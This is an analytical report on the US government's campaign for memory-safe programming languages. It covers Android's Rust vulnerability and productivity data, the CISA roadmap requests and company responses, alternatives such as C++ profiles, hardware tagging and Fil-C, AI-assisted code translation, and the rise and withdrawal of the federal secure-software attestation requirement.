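| Upper end of the 95 percent range for Rust | 1.1 | 1,000 | about 900 times |
| The same, plus Rust bugs not yet found | 2.0 to 2.9 | 1,000 | about 350 to 500 times |
| The same, if comparable C++ is ten times cleaner | 2.0 to 2.9 | 100 | about 35 to 50 times |

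The evidence doesn't firmly support a 1,000-fold reduction in vulnerability density, but it does support a reduction of at least tens of times, even under fairly unfavorable assumptions. Google's evidence on unsafe Rust also holds up well. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. Google had found one vulnerability in those lines, whereas they would contain about 200 if they were as buggy as the historical C and C++, and 20 at a tenth of that rate.

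More bugs have turned up since. In December 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, described memory corruption in Android's Rust version of Binder, the part of the kernel that lets apps and system services communicate. The driver keeps a list in which each item holds the addresses of its neighbours. One thread would move all the items to a temporary list and work through them. If a second thread removed an item at the same time, the two could corrupt the addresses stored in the list. A programmer had marked the removal "unsafe" and justified it in a comment by saying that an item could only be in its own list or in none, which was wrong because the item could also be in the temporary list.

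This bug has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 on OSV. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, thought it less serious. In remarks reproduced by the news site LWN, he wrote that it could only cause a crash and that 159 other kernel CVEs issued the same day were for C code. The comparison is skewed in Rust's favor because nearly all of the kernel is written in C. But he has also said, according to LWN's account of a developers' meeting, that Rust drivers are proving far safer than C ones.

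A second serious flaw in the Rust Binder, also rated 7.8, followed in May 2026 (OSV's *CVE-2026-43434*, 2026). The driver could place pages of memory in the wrong area, so a program could write to pages it should only be able to read. According to Android's *BACKPORT*, the note that accompanies the fix, the driver's design should have made this harmless, but another bug prevented that. Counting both Binder flaws against the same 5 million lines raises Rust's rate to 0.6 per million, still less than a thousandth of Google's figure for C and C++, though the 5 million lines may not include the kernel code.

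A smaller Binder bug shows how Rust handles a mistake outside an unsafe block. stack.watch's *Linux kernel Rust Binder FDA len0 OOB via skip==0* (2026) describes how the driver misread an empty list and tried to write 8 bytes past the end of a buffer. A check caught the attempt, and the driver returned an error. The mistake came from a faulty convention in the C version of Binder.

Results elsewhere suggest that Rust alone did not produce all of Android's gains. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for vulnerabilities, contains 42 memory-safety CVEs in Rust packages from 2018 to 2025. Google reviews unsafe blocks with extra care and still runs defences like Scudo. A company that switched to Rust without such careful review would probably see a smaller gain.

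### Did Rust make the engineers faster?

Google had hoped for fewer vulnerabilities, but Vander Stoep called Rust's effect on development speed the "biggest surprise". In his comparison of Rust and C++ changes from 2023 to 2025, Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer rounds of revision and spent about 25 percent less time in code review, where another engineer checks a change before it goes in. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate was about four times lower in Rust. A rollback is an emergency reversal of a change that turned out to have a bug, and it can block other teams while engineers fix the problem.

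For the comparison, Vander Stoep grouped changes by size, since larger ones take longer to review and fail more often. He included only changes by Google's own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and tracked the figures over three years.

Factors other than the language could also explain Rust's advantage. For example, engineers who chose Rust early may have been more skilled or enthusiastic than average. If that were the main explanation, the advantage should have shrunk as ordinary engineers joined in, but it seems to have grown. Google reported in 2024 that Rust's rollback rate was less than half that of C++, and a year later reported the fourfold difference, though the later figure leaves out small changes.

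The kind of work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Much of the Rust code belongs to new components, where few users depend on old behaviour, while an engineer changing C++ is more likely to be modifying a file that many people have edited over many years. A 200-line change to an old Bluetooth component may well be riskier than 200 lines in a new service, regardless of language. Matching changes by size does not control for this. Vander Stoep could have compared changes to C++ and Rust components of the same age, or the same engineer's work in both languages. Google presumably has the data, but he reported neither comparison.

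There is still a decent case that some of the gain in speed is real. The Rust compiler rejects many mistakes that reviewers would otherwise have to look for or that would show up only after the change was merged. Google's engineers said in a 2022 survey that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct, although their opinions could reflect the same enthusiasm.

### What Google paid, and when it got the money back

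Google spent 18 months adding Rust support to Android before the 2021 announcement. Engineers had to add and maintain a second set of compilers and libraries, update the testing systems and train developers. Google expected extending Rust to more of the operating system to take several more years.

Because the old code stayed, Google also had to make Rust and C++ work together. Rust's guarantee does not extend to the C++ it calls, so the two languages need connecting code that translates the data and specifies which side is responsible for each piece of memory. Some of that code must be unsafe. Google built tools to generate the connecting code, and in 2024 it gave a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. After the CrabbyAVIF bug, it also began developing new training on unsafe code.

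Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes what a single project required in the modem of its Pixel 10 phones. The team replaced the component that reads replies from the internet's address system (DNS) with an open-source Rust library. The library came with more than 30 other packages, and the team first had to adapt some of the code to run without an ordinary operating system. The new code added 371 kilobytes. That was acceptable in a modem with tens of megabytes of code, but Google noted that it could rule out the approach on smaller devices.

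The modem also began using more power and running more slowly in some tests, because Rust's standard routines for copying and filling memory had accidentally replaced faster ones that the modem's engineers had tuned for its hardware. The team had to find the cause before it could fix the problem with a one-line script that removed the Rust versions.

Rust also made some software faster or reduced its memory use. Google requires C or C++ code that handles untrustworthy data to run in a sandbox, a separate process with very few permissions, so that an attacker who takes it over can't do much. Each sandbox uses memory and adds delay, and Rust code can often do without one. Android's new software for ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distance between nearby devices, saved several megabytes of memory by running inside an existing process. Chromium's QR code generator became 20 times faster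 after Google rewrote it in Rust and removed its sandbox.

Google has not published total costs or gains, so outsiders can't say when the programme broke even, only roughly when the gains appeared. Preparation for Rust began in late 2019, and for 18 months Google had almost nothing to show for it. By late 2022 it had 1.5 million lines of Rust with no known memory-safety vulnerabilities, and had saved some memory. Rust changes have needed fewer revisions than C++ changes since at least 2023, the first year in the comparison. They also spent less time in review, and that advantage grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep suspected was because the team had become better at Rust. In Google's own Android code, the amount of new Rust did not exceed the amount of new C++ until 2025.

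The engineering gains became visible about four years after the work began, but the pledge gave its signers one year to show progress. A company that signed in May 2024 and followed Google's schedule would still have been setting up its compilers and tests at the deadline, and could honestly have reported only costs.

Google could afford to wait partly because it was already paying heavily for insecure code, in sandboxes, constant testing and urgent patches. It switched because those costs were rising and it expected to reduce them. The saving to the firm itself (*b* in the first section) was large because Google already bore so much of the cost of its own bugs. A company that ships late patches and leaves its customers to deal with break-ins has much less to save, and its customers have the most to gain from the switch.

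An AI developer considering an alignment practice would want to know which of these companies it resembles. Even Google could not have fully known this in 2019. It foresaw the savings on bug fixing, which were enough to justify starting, but learned about the faster reviews and rarer rollbacks only after its engineers had written enough Rust to compare. Companies that start now can use Google's published training course and tools, so they should spend less than Google did. They will still spend some years maintaining code in two languages while paying for the defences their old code needs.

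## Did the call for memory-safety roadmaps change what companies build with?

Google started moving Android to memory-safe languages for its own reasons, before any government asked. A fair test of the campaign is whether other companies changed languages because the agencies asked them to. The agencies mainly asked these companies to publish a memory-safety roadmap.

### What the agencies asked for

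In the December 2023 guide, CISA and its partner agencies listed six things that a roadmap should contain:

1. Phases with dates and outcomes, such as a comparison of languages, a pilot project and a search for the most dangerous old code.
2. A date after which the company will write new code only in a memory-safe language.
3. A plan for training developers and fitting the new language into the company's tools.
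4. A plan for the outside libraries the product depends on, many of which are in C or C++.
5. Regular public updates, perhaps every three or six months.
6. A commitment to record the type of mistake behind every CVE.

They wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign it, because they saw memory safety as a question of business strategy.

None of this required a company to rewrite an old product. Only the date for new code would firmly change what programmers write, and each company could choose its own date. The agencies advised starting with new and smaller projects. If a team could not move an old program to a memory-safe language, they suggested wrapping it in a small program, written in such a language, that checks the length of every input before passing it on. In the first section's example, the wrapper would reject the 12-character name before the C code received it,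 but it would not fix mistakes deeper inside the C code. The agencies wanted companies to "eventually eliminate" memory-unsafe code but gave no date.

In October 2024 CISA and the FBI wrote that, for existing products in languages such as C and C++, "not having a published memory safety roadmap by January 1, 2026 is dangerous". They addressed companies whose software supports critical infrastructure, and exempted products whose support would end before 2030. They wanted companies to deal first with code that faces the network or handles encryption, and to make a reasonable effort to follow their roadmaps.

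Some press coverage made this sound like a ban. Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, accurately described the request for a roadmap, but someone who read only the headline would have thought the deadline was for abandoning the languages.

CISA and FBI softened the deadline in January 2025, after receiving 78 public comments. They still called it dangerous to have no roadmap, but they removed the date from that sentence and only recommended publishing a roadmap by the end of 2025. They also acknowledged that migration takes significant time and money, and suggested hardware or compiler protections for old code in the meantime. They became slightly firmer on new products, telling companies to develop new product lines in memory-safe languages, whereas the October version had accepted hardware protections as an alternative.

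The date may have mattered more than its voluntary status suggests. Livesay (2025, *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*) called the list controversial and reported that stakeholders saw it as a possible starting point for making software companies legally liable for flaws. A company might reasonably worry about missing a date after the FBI had called doing so "dangerous", even if no law required it to act.

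### What companies had published by the deadline

CISA does not seem to have counted the roadmaps. The agencies asked companies to publish them but gave no central place to send them, and CISA arranged its page of pledge reports by company, so customers could not look up which companies had a roadmap.

At least two companies, and probably others, have published what they call a memory-safety roadmap. Adobe, which was not among the 267 pledge signers discussed earlier, announced one for its desktop products and last updated it in November 2025. F5 (2026), which signed the pledge and makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic, published its roadmap on 13 February 2026, six weeks after the original deadline. The table compares both roadmaps with the six elements the agencies listed.

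| What the agencies asked for | Adobe | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Phases with dates and outcomes | Three groups of measures, no dates | Four tracks, no dates |
| Date for writing new code only in memory-safe languages | None, but Rust and Swift for new safety-critical components | None, but memory-safe languages "where appropriate" |
| Training plan | None | None |
| Plan for outside libraries | An automated inventory of components for desktop releases | None |
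| Regular updates | None promised | Will track vulnerability patterns, no schedule |
| Recording the mistake behind every CVE | None | None |

Neither company named an executive in charge or set a measurable target. Adobe's plan is more concrete than F5's. Four of its six measures would leave the old language in place: an inventory of components, stricter compiler checks, more testing with random input, and sandboxing for the code that reads files. The fifth commits Adobe to Rust and Swift for new safety-critical parts, and the sixth lets it choose between rewriting and containing risky old components. Adobe also said it was "exploring ways" to cut new C and C++ in safety-critical parts to a fraction of current levels. F5 mentioned memory-safe languages only once, as one of several ways to prevent bugs.

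These two documents are still some of the best evidence that the campaign had an effect. Adobe said it designed its plan to align with guidance from CISA and other agencies, and F5 presented its own as following from the pledge. Neither company would probably have published a document with this name if CISA had not asked for one. Adobe might have adopted Rust anyway, since its own assessments had found that memory-safety bugs were the largest category of security problem in its desktop products.

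Other companies wrote less. Citrix (2025) acknowledged in its pledge report that its virtualisation and networking products are inherently exposed to memory corruption. Sophos reported that it already uses memory-safe languages extensively. In CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*, Cloudflare's product chief pointed to a proxy the company had already built in Rust. Microsoft and Fortinet described work under way without giving dates (see the section on the pledge), and Google described results more than plans. These companies all chose to write about memory safety, so the share with anything like a roadmap is probably much lower among the hundreds of other signers.

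### Who adopted Rust outside Android

Microsoft made the biggest public move. In September 2026 one of its engineers said at the RustConf developer conference that Rust was now a "tier-1" language at the company, on a level with C++, C# and TypeScript. According to a French trade-press article, *Microsoft investit massivement dans Rust pour éradiquer les vulnérabilités*, Microsoft has built Rust into the compiler environment its engineers use for C++. The two languages now share the component that turns source code into machine instructions, and more than 100 code repositories already use it. Teams with large C++ products should find it much easier to start adding Rust, because they no longer have to combine the output of two unrelated toolchains.

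C#, which is memory-safe, already had this status, so most of Microsoft's application programmers could already work in a safe language. Rust gives a safe option to the engineers who write drivers, the Windows kernel and the software underneath Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft is rewriting parts of those in Rust and increasingly discourages C++ for new systems work, but it has no plan to rewrite decades of existing code at once. It has not published what share of its new code is in Rust, and 100 repositories is probably a small fraction of what a company that size maintains.

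The campaign doesn't deserve much credit for Microsoft's decision. In September 2022, two months before the NSA's first guidance, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, publicly urged programmers to stop starting new projects in C and C++. The agencies also thanked Microsoft for contributing to the 2023 roadmap guide, so the company had some influence on the government too.

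The Linux kernel accepted its first Rust code in December 2022. Its developers called this an experiment so that they could remove the code if it went badly, and they dropped that label in December 2025. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer who favours Rust drivers, explained in a 2026 talk that Rust is only for new code and the old C will stay.

The kernel's developers also had to settle who would take on the extra work that Rust created. In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained C code that some Rust drivers needed to use, objected that a second language would make the whole project harder to maintain. Linus Torvalds, Linux's lead developer, told him that he could not stop other people's Rust code from using his. A company can settle such a dispute by instructing its staff, but Linux's developers work for many employers. No chief executive could sign a roadmap for Linux, although much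 critical infrastructure runs on it.

In October 2025 Canonical, the maker of the widely used Linux version Ubuntu, switched Ubuntu to a Rust version of sudo, the program that lets an ordinary user run a command as administrator. The C version had a buffer overflow that let any user take full control of the machine, and it had been there for nearly ten years when researchers found it in 2021. Canonical also switched to Rust versions of small commands such as those that copy and list files. Soon afterwards a bug in the new command for printing dates stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically. The old command had no such bug, because decades of use had exposed its mistakes. A rewrite in a safer language loses some of the benefit of that use and can introduce ordinary bugs that no compiler catches.

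Canonical could make the change with fairly little work because others had already written the replacements. Volunteers started the set of small commands more than a decade before Ubuntu adopted it.

### Where little moved

In June 2024 CISA and partner agencies published a study of 172 critical open-source projects. It found that 52 percent contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and that such code made up 55 percent of all lines. The researchers also examined three projects written in memory-safe languages and found that each depended on components written in unsafe ones.

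The study came out only six months after the roadmap guide, so it is most useful as a baseline. Nobody seems to have repeated it. A repeat might show little change even if every project had followed the agencies' advice. A project written entirely in C that grew by 5 percent a year, wrote all its new code in Rust and deleted nothing would still be 78 percent C after five years (1 ÷ 1.05⁵). Google's argument about the age of bugs implies that the project would be much safer than that figure suggests, so the date for new code was the most important item in the agencies' list.

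Some kinds of software face further obstacles. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2024), a witness pointed out that a device maker could write all its own code in Rust and still depend on an operating system written in C. Aviation and car software must also meet safety certification standards, which the witness called an extensive challenge for memory-safe languages. Factory control systems often run on small processors that support fewer languages, and their owners need proof that new code will respond in time. CPO Magazine adds that tightly interconnected old code is hard to replace piece by piece, and that programs slow down when their safe and unsafe parts communicate.

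The October 2024 deadline applied to companies serving critical infrastructure, which includes transport, power and factories. So the agencies put the most pressure on some of the companies that would find the change hardest, presumably because failures there would do the most harm.

### The case for staying with C and C++

Some critics accept that memory-safety bugs are a serious problem but think companies can fix most of them without changing languages. If they are right, a company with no plan to adopt Rust might be making a sensible choice.

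Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, thinks the security of C++ code depends heavily on how well programmers know the language and its tools. He has proposed "profiles", optional modes that restrict what a programmer can write. A profile against buffer overflows, for example, could ban calculations on raw memory addresses and require lists that store their own length. The compiler would enforce most of these restrictions. Old code would still compile with the profile switched off, so a company could tighten its rules one file at a time.

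The agencies argue against relying on developers' skill because bugs have persisted despite decades of heavy spending on training. CISA and its partners wrote that even the most experienced developers introduce significant vulnerabilities. This argument is weaker against C++ profiles, which don't rely on skill alone because the compiler checks their rules. Use-after-free bugs are a stronger objection to profiles. To rule them out, a compiler has to know how long each piece of data will last, as Rust's does, and C++ programmers mostly don't write their code in a way that lets it work this out. A profile strict enough to catch all such bugs would probably reject so much existing code that adopting it would amount to a partial rewrite.

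The committee that standardises C++ left profiles out of the 2026 version of the language and continued work on them separately. It did adopt bounds checks for the standard library, which stop many buffer overflows. Google has reported that switching on similar checks across its servers slowed them by only about 0.3 percent on average. ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach to fixing software development's memory safety* describes how Google is moving to memory-safe languages while also hardening its C and C++. With so small a slowdown, a company with C++ code has little excuse for leaving these checks off, whether or not it wants to use Rust.

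IoT Insider reports that TrustInSoft responded to the "bad practices" list by stressing the "continued relevance" of C and C++. The company has a commercial interest in both languages because it sells tools for analysing code written in them.

Another alternative is memory tagging, a hardware feature that Arm, whose designs are in most phones, has added to some of its processors. The processor gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and stores the same tag in any address that points to it. If a program uses an address whose tag doesn't match, the processor raises an error. When the system takes back a block of memory, it can change the tag so that old addresses stop working. An attacker still has about a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the tag, but a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which may alert somebody. Arm estimates that tagging reduces performance by 1 to 2 percent. Apple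 built a version of it into its new iPhones in September 2025.

CHERI, a research project by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, goes further by having the processor store, alongside each address, the range of memory that address may be used to reach. The British government put £70 million into developing it, and industry added £117 million. Arm shipped a prototype in January 2022, but companies can't use CHERI widely until someone sells ordinary processors that support it.

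The agencies accepted that hardware might protect customers sooner than new languages would, because people replace devices faster than companies rewrite programs. That is true of phones but much less true of power station equipment, which may stay in service for decades.

Fil-C, the newest challenge to Rust, is a compiler for ordinary C and C++ code. It keeps a hidden record of the memory each pointer may access and uses a garbage collector to prevent use-after-free bugs. A program that breaks memory-safety rules stops immediately. Fil-C's developer argues that this makes C safer than Rust, because Rust has "unsafe" blocks.

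In *Memory Safety Absolutists*, Sarnacki (2026), a programmer sympathetic to Rust, replies that Fil-C has drawbacks of its own. It can make a program several times slower, it adds a garbage collector, which some software can't tolerate, and its output can't link with libraries built by an ordinary compiler. It also leaves the bugs in place and turns them into crashes, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to shut a service down. Sarnacki asks whether people would prefer to prevent 99.9 percent of problems in every program or all of them in 90 percent of programs, and admits that he doesn't know the real numbers.

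His invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose there are 100 programs with 1,000 memory-safety bugs each.

| What the owners do | Exploitable bugs left |
|---|---|
| Rewrite all 100 programs in Rust | 100 |
| Compile 90 programs with Fil-C and leave 10 alone | 10,000 |
| Rewrite 10 programs in Rust and leave 90 alone | 90,010 |
| Compile 90 programs with Fil-C and rewrite the other 10 in Rust | 10 |

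Rust does far better than Fil-C if everybody rewrites all their code, but far worse if they can afford to rewrite only a tenth of it. Recompiling a program costs much less than rewriting it, so for old code Fil-C may well prevent more harm per dollar wherever its drawbacks are tolerable. The two tools also complement each other, as Sarnacki says. Programs that can't accept a garbage collector are often a good fit for Rust.

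In November 2026, Rust's critics got better evidence from Microsoft. Bae (2026) reported in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that researchers there had used AI agents to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, which almost every Rust program relies on. In some cases, code with no "unsafe" blocks of its own could trigger undefined behaviour, which Rust is supposed to rule out. Once that happens, the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

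A program written entirely in safe code can still have memory bugs because the libraries it uses can contain unsafe code behind interfaces that look safe. For example, a library function that copies a list might read the list's stated length, reserve that much memory, and then copy items in an unsafe block until the list runs out. If a programmer's custom list gives its length as 10 but supplies 12 items, the function writes past the end of the buffer. The programmer wrote only safe code, so the mistake is in the library, which relied on the stated length. Bae's team traced the bugs to three patterns of misplaced trust of this general kind.

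The usual defence is that Rust concentrates the danger in a few places, which reviewers can find by searching for the word "unsafe", whereas a C programmer can make the same mistake on any line. This is a good argument. A correction to the standard library also helps everyone, but Rust programs normally contain their own copy of the library, so their makers have to rebuild and reissue each one before customers get the correction. The finding therefore weakens the claim that safe Rust code can't have memory-safety bugs. It does little to weaken the claim that Rust code has far fewer of them, for which the Android figures are better evidence.

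### How AI is changing the cost

Tools that mechanically translate C into Rust have existed for years, but they usually produce Rust with most of its code marked "unsafe", so it has nearly all the bugs of the original. A useful translation has to recover information that the C programmer may never have written down. For example, if a function receives the address of a buffer, either that function or its caller has to free the buffer later. In C, which of them does so may be recorded in a comment, or only in the programmer's memory. Rust requires this to be explicit in the code, so somebody has to read every place that uses the function and work it out.

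In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called TRACTOR to automate this work with tools that translate C into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee, a witness reported that even at firms leading this work, people still had to do 95 percent of it and tools did only 5 percent. At that ratio, automation saves little money. If the shares were reversed, a rewrite would cost about a twentieth as much as one done entirely by hand.

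The ratio appears to have changed a lot since then. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written it mostly in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory safety to the programmer. In July 2026 they reported an AI-assisted port to Rust that covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. If one engineer could port and test 200 lines a day, which is only a guess, the same job would have taken about 12 years.

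Most companies should not expect the same result. Anthropic, an AI company, owns Bun and benefits from showing what its models can do. Bun also had a large collection of automated tests, which let its developers check whether each translated part still behaved like the original. Many old C programs have few tests, and their owners would have to write more before they could trust a translation. Running the old and new versions side by side and comparing the results, as the agencies advised in 2023, would help but takes time. Ubuntu's date command also shows that a replacement can pass its tests and still behave incorrectly.

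A port this fast is also hard to review, since a person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 120 hours to read one day's output. The speed also doesn't show how much of the new code is inside unsafe blocks. Bun's port is therefore good evidence that translation now takes much less work, but evidence that the result is safer will have to come from its bug reports over the next few years.

Microsoft is funding research on using AI to translate its old C and C++ code semi-automatically. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer there, wrote that his goal was to eliminate every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030, a clearer target than Adobe or F5 had published. Within a few days he clarified that this was a research project and did not commit Microsoft to anything.

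### Did falling cost matter more than the campaign?

The timing of the code changes suggests that the falling cost of switching and companies' own bug problems drove them more than the campaign did. Google, Microsoft and the Linux developers had all committed to Rust, or begun preparing for it, before the NSA published its first guidance in November 2022. Cloudflare had built its Rust proxy before the pledge existed. By 2026 the officials who led the campaign had left, but Microsoft still promoted Rust to tier 1 and Bun moved to Rust. In the terms of the first section, the agencies were trying to raise what customers would pay for safer software (*p*) and reduce what a firm would lose to its rivals (*s*), while engineers were reducing the cost of the change (*c*), first with better compilers and bridging tools and lately with AI.

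AI translation can't explain much of the adoption before 2026, because it wasn't good enough. Companies such as Google and Microsoft had already paid to reduce the cost of adding new Rust code to old products. They had the most bugs to prevent and could spread the expense over enormous amounts of code. Smaller firms can now use the resulting tools. The campaign may have helped by giving engineers at those firms an official document to show their managers, though that effect would be almost impossible to see from outside.

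The campaign's clearest products are therefore the roadmaps. On the most generous reading, it led some companies to write down, and perhaps speed up, a change they already had reasons to make. The evidence for this mostly concerns a few large or newsworthy adopters. A better test would follow a sample of firms that had no memory-safe systems code in 2023 and ask when they started and why. Dates in the roadmaps would have made that much easier. For example, if Adobe and F5 had given the year they would stop writing new C++, an outsider could later check whether they moved sooner once translating code became cheap.

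## Did purchasing rules and public criticism move vendors, and what was later withdrawn?

The pledge and the request for roadmaps were voluntary, and a company could ignore both without losing sales. The US government had more leverage as a customer. In 2022 it told federal agencies to use only software whose makers had signed an attestation that they follow listed secure development practices. It withdrew the requirement in January 2026.

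### Where the attestation rule came from

The rule was a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020. SolarWinds sells software for managing networks, and hackers broke into the system that assembled its updates and added their own code. Customers, including several federal agencies, installed the updates because they trusted the company. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the attestation form to this attack and some smaller ones.

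In May 2021 President Biden ordered the government to buy only securely developed software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to define what that meant, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to make agencies comply (OMB 2022). NIST published its recommended practices, the Secure Software Development Framework, in February 2022. OMB issued the rule that September in a memo from its director, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young 2022). The rule covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and the software inside devices, if the supplier had developed the product or released a major new version after the memo's date.

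Young gave CISA 120 days to produce a standard form, but CISA took about 18 months. According to Crowell & Moring's *Softening the Blow*, agencies originally had to collect signatures for software the government considers critical by 12 June 2023. Three days earlier, Young's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) postponed all the deadlines until after the form was ready. CISA released the form in March 2024, so agencies had to collect signatures for critical software by about June and for everything else by about September. The requirement was therefore in full force for only about 16 months.

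Young's 2023 memo also narrowed the rule. Agencies did not need attestations for software that is free to the public, because users of a free product cannot negotiate with its maker. Her example was web browsers, which contain a lot of C++ and constantly process data from strangers. The Chromium browser was one of the two sources of the campaign's 70 percent figure. So the rule exempted some of the software in which memory-safety bugs matter most.

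### What a supplier signed

The final text is in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices:

1. Protect the systems on which staff write and build the software, for instance by separating them from one another, monitoring them and requiring MFA.
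2. Make a good-faith effort to keep the source code trustworthy, with automated tools that check both the company's own code and outside components.
3. Keep records of where the code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. Check for vulnerabilities regularly and before each release, have a process for dealing with them, and run a disclosure programme for outsiders who find flaws.

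The first three mainly guard against attacks like SolarWinds, in which someone tampers with the product before it ships. The fourth deals more directly with the company's own programming mistakes, but it only requires a process for handling them and doesn't limit how many may remain. The form doesn't mention memory-safe languages, so a supplier could have signed it and then started a new product in C without violating it.

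Federal purchasing power never backed the call for memory safety, although CISA presented the form as reinforcing its secure-by-design principles. The government used that power, its strongest tool, for practices that many large suppliers already followed, and relied on persuasion for memory safety, which was expensive.

Software companies also got some of the wording changed. CISA received 110 sets of comments on the form, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. Earlier drafts accepted only the signature of the chief executive or chief operating officer, and the supplier had to promise to warn "all impacted" agencies if it stopped following a practice. An industry coalition objected that companies can't know every agency that uses their products. The final version relaxed both rules. Suppliers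 had to notify only the agencies to which they had sent the form, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. Both changes seem reasonable, and neither removed a practice from the list.

### What proof the government wanted, and what a lie could cost

A supplier's signature was enough, with no evidence attached, unless an agency asked for more. The agency could request evidence such as a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, and could require an outside assessment if the product was critical.

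A company that couldn't truthfully sign could instead name the practices it did not follow, explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan with dates for adopting them. The agency could keep using the product if it found this satisfactory and asked the budget office for an extension. Otherwise, it had to stop. That penalty is harsh in principle, but no supplier appears to have publicly lost a federal customer this way.

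Lying on the form was riskier than failing to comply. The form warned that a wilfully false statement might violate a criminal statute, which carries up to five years in prison. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also linked the form to the False Claims Act, under which a company that deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the money. But the signer attested only "to the best of my knowledge", and phrases such as "good-faith effort" are open to interpretation. An executive who sincerely but wrongly believed that the company's testing was consistent would not have lied.

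The size of the penalty also matters less than the chance of getting caught. Suppose adopting the practices would cost a supplier $500,000, and a false signature would cost it $10 million if the government found out. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of lying is $100,000, so a company that cared only about money would lie. With a 10 percent chance, the expected cost is $1 million, so it would adopt the practices. The break-even point is 5 percent.

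These numbers are invented, though the $10 million is close to the amount in a real case. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold agencies systems with known security weaknesses and misrepresented their security. Illumina did not admit liability. The case did not rest on the attestation form, so a supplier that misleads the government about security can still face penalties now that the form is optional.

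### The attempt to add checks

The Biden administration tried to raise the chance of discovery in its last week. An order of 16 January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), complained that some suppliers "commit to following cybersecurity practices, yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". It set out a sequence of new steps:

- The budget office would propose contract language requiring suppliers to send CISA their attestations in a form that computers can read, with evidence to back them and a list of the civilian agencies they sold to.
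- The officials in charge of the general federal purchasing regulations would then start turning this language into a rule.
- CISA would check that every attestation was complete, and test a sample of them against the evidence.
- The National Cyber Director would publish the results with the names of the suppliers and products, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

Publishing the results might have mattered more than prosecution. A hospital or a bank could have looked up which suppliers had failed the federal check, which would have given private buyers information about security that they normally can't see. In the terms of the first section, this could have raised *p*, what customers will pay for a safer product, well beyond the federal government.

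None of this happened, because President Trump signed an order on 6 June 2025 that deleted the whole passage. If every office had used all its allotted time, CISA's checks would have begun in mid-July at the earliest. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), kept NIST's work on updating its framework and left the 2021 order and Young's memos in place. Suppliers still had to sign attestations, but without the new checks. Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025) described the attestation requirement as "in limbo".

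It ended on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the new budget director, rescinded both of Young's memos. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and decide for themselves how to judge its security. They may keep using the form and write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials. For cloud services, Vought told them to ask for a list of what is running in the live system, which may differ from what the supplier tested.

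### Was the rule burdensome, and did it do anything?

In his January 2026 memo, Vought argued that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it stopped agencies from tailoring their requirements and ignored insecure hardware. The memo is short and contains no figures. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had made the main charge in almost the same words in June 2025, but about the January 2025 order. That order included a plan to collect and check evidence, whereas the form Vought was criticizing required none.

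The charge that the requirement was "burdensome" is the weaker of the two criticisms. CISA estimated that one response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 5,000 suppliers each filled in one form, the whole industry would spend about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. The estimate is probably too low, because lawyers are unlikely to let a chief executive sign under threat of prosecution after a single afternoon's work. But even ten times as much work would be small for an industry of this size. Companies that had to adopt the practices would spend more on doing so than on the form, and the government wanted them to bear that cost.

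The charge that the policy was "unproven" is much harder to assess. CISA collected the forms in an online repository, which the government's data catalogue lists as non-public. By June 2024 the budget office was supposed to start counting the products that fell short of the minimum, but no such count seems to have appeared. A commentator at Federal News Network had argued against judging the policy by the number of forms submitted, but the public did not get even that number. The strongest official evidence that signatures weren't enough was the Biden administration's own complaint about suppliers that promised good practice and left known flaws unfixed. Both administrations therefore doubted the value of attestation alone. Biden's officials wanted to add checks that could have shown whether it worked, while Trump's officials removed the checks and then the requirement.

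SAFECode, a software industry group that promotes secure development, disagreed with the withdrawal. It "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". It said that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework already, and that suppliers only had to state that they followed the selected practices. Its main complaint had been that the rule covered too little of the framework. It also valued having one set of requirements for the whole government, and warned that if each agency wrote its own, suppliers would spend time on paperwork instead of improving their software.

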